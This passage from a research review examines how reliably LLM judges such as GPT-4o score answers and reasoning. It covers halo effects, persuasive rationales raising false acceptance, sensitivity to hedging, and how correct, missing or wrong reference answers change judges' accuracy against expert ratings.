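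This matters for GPT-4o because researchers usually give a judge the whole rationale at once. The figures for single steps suggest that a model can be fairly good at telling whether one statement follows from others and still be a poor judge of a long chain of reasoning. But GPT-4o was not among the judges, and a false step in mathematics is often both a logical and a factual error.

### Whether a causal chain is complete and true

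In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the mathematical solutions and asked the same three judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. The average score was still about 3 with 70% of the middle steps removed. The correct scores came from GPT-4.1, which saw the full solution and the deleted steps, rather than from people, but a 3 is clearly generous for reasoning with so much missing. The researchers conclude that the judges treated text that read smoothly as complete.

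If GPT-4o does the same with biological explanations, it will over-rate a mechanism that skips the steps between a drug and its side effect. An expert would notice the gap because they know which steps belong there. A judge therefore needs subject knowledge to assess whether a mechanism is complete, as well as to check its individual claims.

*PertReason* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for how disturbing a cell changes its behaviour, shows that a chain of reasoning can also look complete but be wrong. The researchers corrupted explanations while keeping their structure coherent. A rule-based review against biological evidence found little support for these versions and substantial support for explanations from the researchers' own models. A judge that scored only structure would have no basis for rating the better explanations higher.

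Experts can't always tell whether a mechanism is correct either. A biologist who checked the benchmark's 160 reference mechanisms against the literature found that 58.1% were supported, 3.1% were unsupported and 38.8% were uncertain. If a study has experts rate uncertain mechanisms 3 out of 5, a judge that gives one a 4 will appear to overrate it, even though nobody knows whether it is correct.

The wording of factual criteria can also make them overlap with logic. The factuality prompt in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) penalises both false claims and "unsupported assertions", and it allows the support to come from the rationale itself. A true claim can therefore lose points for factuality because the rationale didn't argue for it. A study that used this prompt to compare agreement on factuality with agreement on logic would be comparing two criteria that partly measure the same thing.

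### The halo effect

Even well-separated criteria don't guarantee separate judgments. A halo effect could lead a judge that likes a rationale's argument to over-rate its facts as well. Suppose the judge's factual score is a mixture of what the facts deserve and its overall impression:

factual score = (1 − w) × score the facts deserve + w × overall impression

Here w is the weight on the overall impression, from 0 to 1. If the facts in the grapefruit rationale deserve a 1 but its clear argument earns an overall impression of 4, a judge with w = 0.5 gives it 2.5 for facts. The judge may identify the opening claim as false and still score the facts too high.

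*Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of this problem. Eight biomedical experts and a panel of three newer AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Mistral Medium, version 2604) rated 80 summaries of research articles for coherence, fluency, relevance and factual consistency. The panel did not include GPT-4o, and its score was the median of the three judges' ratings.

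On average, the panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ratings on the same criterion, compared with 0.82 between one expert and the average of the others. But the panel's scores also had an average correlation of 0.85 with the experts' ratings on different criteria. A panel score for fluency, for example, would predict the experts' ratings of the facts almost as well as a panel score for the facts would. Baumgärtel and colleagues conclude that the panel measured overall quality rather than four separate qualities.

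Part of this pattern probably comes from the choice of summaries, which came from the two highest-ranked and the two lowest-ranked of 62 summarisation methods. The experts gave the two best methods an average above 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and gave the two worst much lower scores. With such a contrast, even a judge that scored each criterion independently would show high correlations between them. A judge's correlations should therefore be compared with those between the experts' own ratings on different criteria. The experts did distinguish the criteria in at least one case, since they gave one of the weak methods an average of 3.67 for fluency but only 2.17 for factual consistency.

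GPT-4o's scores also show signs of a halo effect. In the Polish exam, the committee's marks for GPT-4.1's judgment ranged from 0% to 90% of the maximum, depending on the criterion, while GPT-4o's marks ranged from 75% to 100%. But in Pathak and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores differed from its other scores, so if there was a halo effect, it affected the logical criteria much more than the factual one.

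Missing knowledge of the pharmacology would lead a judge to over-rate false claims, but not particularly to mark down familiar true ones. A halo effect should also lead it to under-rate true claims in a badly argued text. The earlier example with three true sentences and a missing link deserves a 5 for facts, but if its overall impression is a 2, the formula gives it 3.5. Researchers could therefore tell the two explanations apart by having GPT-4o and experts score rationales that combine good facts with bad logic, and the reverse.

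## Whether fluent reasoning leads GPT-4o to accept false answers

If a halo effect can inflate a rationale's factual score, fluent reasoning might also lead a judge to accept a false answer. This is easier to test, because researchers can show a judge the same answer with and without its rationale and compare the verdicts. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this with ten judges, including GPT-4o, in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*.

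### The same answers with and without a rationale

Tu and colleagues used 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K and MATH500 contain math problems. The answers came from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and, for some datasets, from DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges had no reference answers. They replied "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct, which counted as acceptance, and "uncertain" otherwise.

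The paper reports four measures. Alignment is the share of verdicts that match the answer key, and the pass rate is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The other two, "overconfidence" and "conservativeness", correspond to false acceptance and false rejection. The paper defines overconfidence as a share of the wrong answers, but its figures add up only if they are shares of all answers:

pass rate = correct answers + false acceptances − false rejections

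For example, 46.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to Natural Questions were correct. Without the rationales, GPT-4o's false acceptances were 9.2%, its false rejections 2.8% and its pass rate 52.8%, which is 46.4 + 9.2 − 2.8. Since 53.6% of the answers were wrong, GPT-4o accepted 9.2 / 53.6, or about 17%, of the wrong ones. The table gives the converted figures for all four models on Natural Questions:

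| Answers by | Correct answers | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted without the rationale | Wrong answers GPT-4o accepted with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 32% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 17% | 87% |

Qwen3-8B's rationales barely changed how often GPT-4o accepted wrong answers. These false acceptances went from 23.4% of all Qwen3-8B's answers without the rationales to 22.0% with them. The rationales of the two larger Qwen3 models led GPT-4o to accept slightly more wrong answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales, GPT-4o accepted 234 of that model's 268 wrong answers, up from 46 without them.

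Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning easily sways weaker judges, while stronger ones, among which they count GPT-4o, use it more selectively. This holds for the answers from Qwen3. Qwen3-14B's rationales, for instance, raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 51% to 88%, a far larger rise than GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales misled the strong judges too, so GPT-4o's apparent selectivity depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant judge, accepted 63% of the wrong answers when shown DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales, up from 12%.

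The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales seem plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how polished each model's rationales were. The rationales may also have differed in length, in how much invented supporting detail they contained, or in how openly they expressed doubt.

GPT-4o's generosity also distorted comparisons between models, because it differed from one model to another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 10.8 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B, but their pass rates differed by only 1.0 point when GPT-4o was given just the answers, and by 34.8 points when it was given the rationales as well. GPT-4o ranked DeepSeek-V3.1 higher both times, but the gap with rationales was more than three times the true one. Correcting the scores with known error rates would require separate rates for each model.

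### When the rationale helps

On mathematics, a rationale can give the judge information it needs. When GPT-4o saw only DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the GSM8K problems, it rejected about a third of the correct ones, presumably because it had to reply without working through the problem. With the rationale, it rejected only 2% of them, and its alignment with the answer key rose from 66.4% to 95.0%.

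Despite the improvement, GPT-4o accepted more wrong answers when it saw the rationale. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22 of the 500 problems wrong, and GPT-4o accepted 5 of those answers without the rationale and 16 with it. With so few wrong answers, a few mistakes in the answer key could change these counts considerably.

GPT-4o accepted few wrong answers to the harder MATH500 problems, even when it saw the rationale. On a balanced subset of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, it accepted one wrong answer without the rationale and six with it. On the full set of Qwen3-8B's answers, it accepted six of the 76 wrong ones without the rationale and seven with it. GPT-4o therefore seems much harder to mislead when the reasoning contains calculations than when it contains claims about the world, although DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't write any of the MATH500 rationales that GPT-4o judged.

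*C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike's study of mathematical reasoning, suggests why. Phrases such as "just need" and "cancel" were unusually common in the bad steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted, while fractions, roots and other concrete mathematical objects were more common in the bad steps it caught. o4-mini apparently did better when it had something specific to check, which a sentence about a liver enzyme doesn't offer.

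### Irrelevant sentences in the rationale

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's rationales for Natural Questions. One of them, for example, stated that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The sentences were true and well written, but had nothing to do with the question. In other versions, the researchers made some or all of them false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. These are GPT-4o's pass rates:

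| Sentences added | At the start of the rationale | At the end of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Four true | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| Three true, one false | 13.4% | 35.8% |
| All false | 23.4% | 36.2% |

Four true sentences added at the start cut GPT-4o's pass rate by 30 points, even though they had no bearing on whether the answer was right. A judge that assessed only the answer would have ignored them. Since 44.8% of the answers in this test were correct and GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of all answers, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. Breaking the flow of the reasoning therefore made GPT-4o reject correct answers without making it better at spotting wrong ones.

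Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges use fluency as a cue. "Fluency" is slightly misleading, because each added sentence is fluent but unrelated to the question. The position of these sentences also matters, and the researchers compare this to how a human reader may dismiss a whole argument because of an early mistake but forgive a late one. A reader might also reasonably suspect that a rationale about the Pacific Ocean belongs to a different question.

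False sentences had a smaller and less regular effect. When the four sentences came at the start of the rationale, making one false lowered the pass rate by another 5 points, and making two or three false lowered it to about 8%, but making all four false raised it to 23.4%. The appendix seems to have swapped the texts for three and four false sentences, but the pattern is uneven either way. Most of the fall came from adding irrelevant true sentences. If GPT-4o mainly checked the facts in a rationale, we would expect false sentences to do much more damage than true ones.

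Disrupting Qwen3-8B's rationales lowered GPT-4o's pass rate, but this doesn't prove that fluent reasoning makes GPT-4o more lenient. The intact rationales hadn't raised the pass rate, since GPT-4o accepted 50.6% of the answers without a rationale and 48.6% with one. The evidence that reasoning can lead GPT-4o to accept a false answer comes from DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales, which the researchers didn't disrupt.

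### A lower bar or worse discrimination

A rationale can increase false acceptance in two ways. It may lower the judge's bar, so that the judge accepts more answers of every kind, or it may make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated the two with signal detection theory, which uses these formulas:

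d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges that can read images, none of them GPT-4o, on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges accepted 58% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 70% when they saw a plain justification. The share of right answers they accepted also rose, from 77% to 87%. On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer (c fell by 0.39) but hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′).

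The same formulas can be applied to GPT-4o's results on Natural Questions in the study by Tu and colleagues:

| Answers by | d′ without the rationale | d′ with the rationale | c without the rationale | c with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.39 | 1.39 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.59 | 1.61 | −0.34 | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.50 | 0.68 | −0.30 | −1.48 |

With rationales from the two Qwen3 models, GPT-4o, like the judges in the image study, became more willing to accept answers but stayed just as good at telling right from wrong. A researcher could counter that shift by requiring a higher score for acceptance. With DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales, GPT-4o's willingness to accept answers rose much more, and it also became much worse at telling right from wrong, which a stricter threshold wouldn't fix. It accepted 97% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones, so its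 verdicts carried little information about which answers were right.

Cai and colleagues also found that generic text that looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation written for a different question made them much stricter, which fits the insertion test. Judges seem more likely to accept an answer when the explanation specifically supports it. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better on average than plain justifications.

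Missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation either, since knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges. They answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to the same questions, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them.

Prompt instructions only partly kept judges from accepting wrong answers. Telling ten of the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%. The effects varied by model, and one judge rejected slightly fewer wrong answers after the conservative instruction.

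### Hedged answers

GPT-4o reacts to how confidently an answer is worded, as well as to the reasoning. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that", which don't change whether the answer is correct. GPT-4o was then given a reference and marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

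Hedging reduced GPT-4o's accuracy most on correct answers, from 92.7% to 73.7% for those written by GPT-4 and from 88.9% to 82.3% for those from Microsoft's Newbing. GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, so it had become stricter. Across right and wrong answers from both systems, its accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%. Hedging barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them.

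GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer of GPT-4's correct answers when they included confident phrases than when they had no added phrase. Phrases expressing doubt also counted against an answer. This could partly explain why DeepSeek-V3.1's rationales were so much more effective than Qwen3's, if the Qwen3 models express more doubt in theirs. Tu and colleagues did not test that possibility.

GPT-4o may mark down a medical or scientific rationale for admitting that the evidence is weak, while an expert may prefer that rationale. This is a problem for anyone who uses GPT-4o to compare such rationales.

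### From short answers to specialist analysis

The experiment by Tu and colleagues differs from the scoring of expert rationales in several ways. The factual answers were a few words long and were checked against an answer key rather than by a panel of experts. The judges also had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Reasoning might have helped, although Cai and colleagues found that explanations still raised the scores of wrong answers when their judges reasoned before deciding.

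The biggest difference is that GPT-4o was judging the answer, not the rationale. A rubric that made it check each claim might have helped it notice errors it wasn't told to look for. Tu and colleagues argue, however, that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably, because it would have to verify many intermediate claims instead of one. This is plausible for specialist facts, but less so for a rationale that contradicts itself, since a judge can notice a contradiction without knowing which statement is true.

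*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to specialist work, though it uses newer judges. The researchers had a language model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One version produced its analysis in a single step, while the other followed a series of prompts telling it to bring out hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

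Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the single-step ones, depending on the field. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also scored them higher, by somewhat smaller margins. Of four experts who didn't know which version they were reading, two preferred the single-step version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

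The AI judges gave the structured analyses their biggest advantage for bringing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simpler version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A judge that rewards a rationale for spelling things out may therefore give high marks for true statements that experts already know. This error is different from accepting a false claim, and a factual rubric wouldn't correct it.

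When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked two families of models which version was better, the models chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the preference is intrinsic to the judges and not a product of the rubric. The result shows that the original rubric wasn't needed to produce the preference, but not whether a rubric that rewarded new information and penalised unsupported claims would have reversed it. There were only four experts across three fields, so their disagreement may reflect personal taste as much as expertise.

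## Whether a reference answer removes the over-rating

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the judges had only their own knowledge and the rationale to go on. Showing the judge a correct answer is the obvious remedy, and it worked well for GPT-4o on the short answers in VERA, the benchmark of spoken questions. Specialist explanations are harder to judge this way because a reference rarely covers everything a model might write.

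### GPT-4o with and without a correct answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested references on questions with clear right answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects the year-end accounts. Each came with a worked answer, and the work took about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if it contained any error. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

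GPT-4o and four open-weight models then acted as judges. In one task they marked single responses as correct or incorrect, and in another they picked the correct response from a pair. They did this with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, and with the human-written answer. Since GPT-4o had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives its kappa with the human annotators:

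| Task | GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single responses | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Pairs | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's verdicts on single responses were barely better than chance for questions it couldn't answer, and using its own wrong answer as a reference didn't help. With a human-written reference, kappa rose to 0.81. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the improvement must have come from the change of reference. This supports the critics who blame missing knowledge over those who blame the rubric. GPT-4o got about three in ten of the questions wrong, and the share would presumably be larger in a more specialised field.

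With a human-written reference, GPT-4o surprisingly agreed with the annotators less on single responses to questions it could answer (a kappa of 0.59) than on those it couldn't (0.81). This gap may have more to do with how kappa is calculated than with how well GPT-4o judged. The other models probably also did well on the questions GPT-4o could answer, and kappa falls when most responses deserve the same label. A judge that correctly labels 90% of right responses and 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses are right, but only 0.67 if 85% are.

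The quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. When grading single responses with human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, had kappas of 0.52 and 0.13. The two models could answer different sets of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the same set of responses.

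A model can write the reference, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's expert-approved answers, and 0.46 when given no reference. Checking a model's answers may therefore be enough, and it should cost less than writing new ones.

On average across the judges, human-written references reduced both false acceptance and false rejection. They also reduced the judges' bias towards their own work, but judges still falsely accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models.

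### Generosity when there is no reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026) test over-rating more directly in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Across three languages, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding one changed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements.

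The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how badly judging without a reference usually goes. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. This is practical for anyone scoring thousands of rationales, since experts would need to write references only for the sample.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the judges' ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to judges seeing each response in isolation, where most seem strong.

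A judge without a reference answer can also reject too many correct answers. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded numerical answers about perovskite solar cells. Without reference answers, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. With them, these rates fell to 0.1% and 2.3%. Only about a fifth of the answers were right, so without references the judge accepted more wrong answers than it rejected right ones, and slightly overestimated accuracy.

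The reference answer helped less when the judge was weak. Even with it in the prompt, Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers, so a small model can fail at even a simple comparison.

### A reference for each step

A correct final answer does little to help a judge rate the rationale that leads to it. MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues' set of 500 medical questions, instead provides a step-by-step expert rationale for each question. Two physicians annotated each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

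The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sees the question, the model's whole rationale and one expert step at a time. It decides whether the rationale supports that step, and a script then calculates the score:

score = expert steps supported by the rationale / all expert steps

The judge can look for each step anywhere in the rationale, so the model doesn't have to follow the expert's order or use the same number of steps. In a version without the expert steps, the judge estimates how many steps the question requires and then how many of them the rationale covers. Zhou and colleagues compared both versions with medical experts' scores for twelve models. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated:

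| Scored by | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.453 | 0.759 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini with expert steps | 0.482 | 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini without them | 0.823 | 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |

Med42-70B came last on all three sets of scores. GPT-4o-mini over-rated it by 0.370 without the expert steps and by only 0.029 with them, a reduction of more than 90%. The steps also greatly improved the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the models and the experts' ranking. Without them, the two rankings were almost unrelated, which weakens the argument that a judge that scores every model too high can still compare them.

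The scores were probably high partly because the judge had to determine which steps a good rationale needs. If it took those steps partly from the rationale it was scoring, it would find nearly all of them there. The prompt without the expert steps still included the answer to the question. If that answer was correct, as seems likely, then a reference for the final answer alone did little to prevent the over-rating.

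Zhou and colleagues also report how often the judge and the experts agreed about what the rationales got right. Precision, the fraction of the judge's positive verdicts that the experts agreed with, averaged 0.849, and recall, the fraction of the experts' positive verdicts that the judge agreed with, averaged 0.839. Because precision and recall are so close, the judge gives credit wrongly about as often as it withholds it wrongly, which helps to explain why its average scores are so accurate.

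The judge still makes errors, however. For MedGemma-27B, the best model, the judge's precision was 0.900 and its recall 0.922. If we treat the model's expert score of 0.759 as the share of steps it covered, the judge credited about 32% of the steps that the experts found missing. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the judge can wrongly accept many missing steps even when its average score is only 0.010 too high. The same calculation gives about 17% for Med42-70B.

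In one false acceptance, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for an idea that Qwen3-32B had considered and later rejected. A judge that checks one step at a time against the whole rationale can easily make this mistake, because the matching words do appear in the text. The problem could be common with models that reason at length, since they often abandon earlier ideas. In a false rejection, the judge marked key information as missing, while the experts found the essential elements in the rationale.

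Expert steps also didn't stop very weak judges from over-rating. When Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score Llama-3.3-70B's rationales, the larger ones gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553. Three small Llama models gave averages between 0.704 and 0.891, although they were given the same expert steps.

### False claims that the steps don't cover

A more basic limitation is that the formula measures only how much of the expert's reasoning appears in the rationale, so anything the model adds, true or false, leaves the score unchanged.

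Suppose the experts give three steps for the grapefruit question: the juice blocks the enzyme, more simvastatin therefore reaches the blood, and the excess can damage muscle. Suppose also that a model's rationale states all three steps but adds two false claims, that simvastatin is an antibiotic and that doubling the dose prevents the damage. The rationale scores 1.0 because it covers every expert step. If the judge instead scored the share of the rationale's own claims that are true, the score would be 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

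The close match with the medical experts doesn't weaken this objection, because the experts used the same kind of formula, counting the steps a question required and the steps the rationale contained. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini can recognise the content of a good medical explanation when it has a list to check against, but not whether it would notice a dangerous addition.

A scorer can treat every claim outside the reference as unsupported, but then a rationale can lose points for true additions, as with the judge in *ToxReason*. If the scorer ignores such claims, false ones go unpenalized. If it checks them one by one, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge again, which was the original problem.

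This may partly explain why GPT-4o over-rated legal texts in the Zurich and Polish exams despite having a reference, since no reference can list every law a model might invent. It doesn't explain the high marks for Bielik's judgment, where the main fault was missing analysis.

### When the reference makes GPT-4o too strict

References can also cause under-rating. In *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o judged its own answers to questions about South Korea's statutory fire-safety rules, using official replies from the National Fire Agency as references. It accepted 62.1% of the answers, while human raters accepted 72.0%, because its false rejections far outnumbered its false acceptances. Any preference for its own writing was clearly too weak to make it lenient here.

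The paper gives two explanations for the false rejections, that the answers were vague and that GPT-4o penalised answers for giving more detail than a short official reply. Vagueness and extra detail are opposites, but both explanations could be true if GPT-4o marked down any answer that differed noticeably from the reference.

In the example of excessive detail, a questioner asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official reply cited an exemption for places such as barns, where outside air flows in, and advised consulting the local fire station. The answer under review listed that exemption and seven others. The human raters accepted the answer, but GPT-4o rejected it. The rejection had some basis, because the list included bathrooms and places with corrosive gas, which have little to do with an open ramp. The raters weren't fire-safety specialists,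 so some of the "false" rejections may have been reasonable.

The prompt probably contributed too. It allowed GPT-4o to accept an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and it required a single-digit reply with no explanation. GPT-4o could reject a true but incomplete answer under that rule without misjudging any fact.

A judge that is too strict can distort comparisons, just as one that is too generous can. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested whether language models recall a fact more easily when they are given the beginning of the answer. When a judge that had the correct answers was checked against the researchers' labels, 13 of the 14 disagreements were false rejections. The judge under-rated accuracy by 6.3 percentage points without the cue and by 9.3 with it, so the cue appeared to raise accuracy by 20.1 points rather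 than the 23.1 implied by the labels. The sample was small, and the interval around the 23.1-point estimate runs from 11.8 to 29.9, but the judge's errors differed between the two conditions.

A reference is more likely to mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a reference raised the accuracy of Kev-4B, a small judge, to 88.0% on questions with checkable answers. On tasks that tested whether a response followed precise instructions, its accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found signs that a reference also led the judge to flag more correct sentences in summaries as errors. This evidence is weaker because the increase was statistically significant under only one of two ways of scoring the judge's replies.

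Scientific explanations fall in between. There may be only one correct account of how grapefruit juice affects simvastatin, but a model can explain it at different levels of detail, and an uncertain mechanism may have several defensible explanations. A reference that lists the essential steps should cause fewer false rejections than a single sample answer, provided the judge accepts different wording.

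### References that are wrong

MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 they wanted to use and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They rewrote these by hand before the experiment.

They also tested bad references by editing the human-written ones to contain a mistake that changed the final answer. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 without any reference, and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. With the edited references, the judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many right ones. A slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one, presumably because the judge can detect that the irrelevant one doesn't apply.

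*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested how judges other than GPT-4o respond to a wrong reference answer. The judges checked the values that AI agents enter when they call a software tool. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, the judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

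Judges don't always follow a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases where a judge identified the reference as mistaken and graded the response correctly. Researchers would want this, but it also means the same judge may overrule a correct reference that conflicts with an error of its own.

### Source evidence in place of a reference

Researchers can give the judge documents to check claims against instead of a finished answer. This suits rationales with many claims, because nobody has to anticipate each one, but it may be less accurate than a reference answer when there is a single right answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the correct answer. The paper notes that the last result is partly mechanical,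 because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept.

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) checked models' claims about clinical trials against the trial reports. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, read reports of 97 trials and assessed the risk that each trial's methods had biased its results. They answered a standard series of questions and explained each answer. A search program then found the five passages of the report that best matched the question, the answer and the explanation. GPT-5 read these passages and decided whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. It had to quote the text behind its verdict so that a person could check the verdict.

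The models agreed with human reviewers on the broad direction of their judgments 90% to 98% of the time, but GPT-5 found support in the passages for only 60% to 65% of the claims. A model can therefore reach the same conclusion as an expert without giving reasons that the source supports, and a judge that compares only conclusions would miss this.

Some of the unsupported claims may be true. Liang and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it, even if another part of the report does. Some correct answers are also hard to support with a quotation, such as the answer that a report doesn't describe how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. A retrieval-based judge may therefore under-rate factual correctness where a judge without evidence would over-rate it. GPT-5 was also checking its own claims, and it scored slightly higher than the other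 two models, with 64.3% supported.

Incomplete evidence can also make a judge less careful. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied a specific error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 internet technical standards, each replaced by a later one. The judges saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both versions. The researchers had removed any mention of the replacement from the abstracts, so the judges had to infer it.

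Some prompts added a line from a record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught:

| Judge | With the documents alone | With the documents and the incomplete record |
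|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it, even though they still had the documents needed to work out the answer. In most of the missed cases, they reported no problem. Changing the record's wording to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't fix this.

Shah and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and a list of replaced standards is much simpler than an expert rationale. But a reference that leaves out a drug interaction might have a similar effect, if the judge treats the omission as evidence that there is nothing to check. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. It also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Gemma, the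 smallest of the four, recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches.

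## How far experts agree with each other

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the expert rating as the correct one. But experts also disagree with each other, and when two experts give the same rationale different scores, no judge can match both. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge classified how chatbots respond when users dispute their claims. The judge's kappa with one expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between that expert and a second expert, who saw neither set of labels.

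The rate at which experts agree with each other is known as the human ceiling, although a judge can exceed it. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged which of two AI-written research reports was better. It agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that is always right will agree with each of them 70% of the time. A judge that only reaches the ceiling may therefore be wrong as often as an individual expert. The study used only ten pairs of reports, so GPT-5.5 may be much less accurate than the always-right judge in this example.

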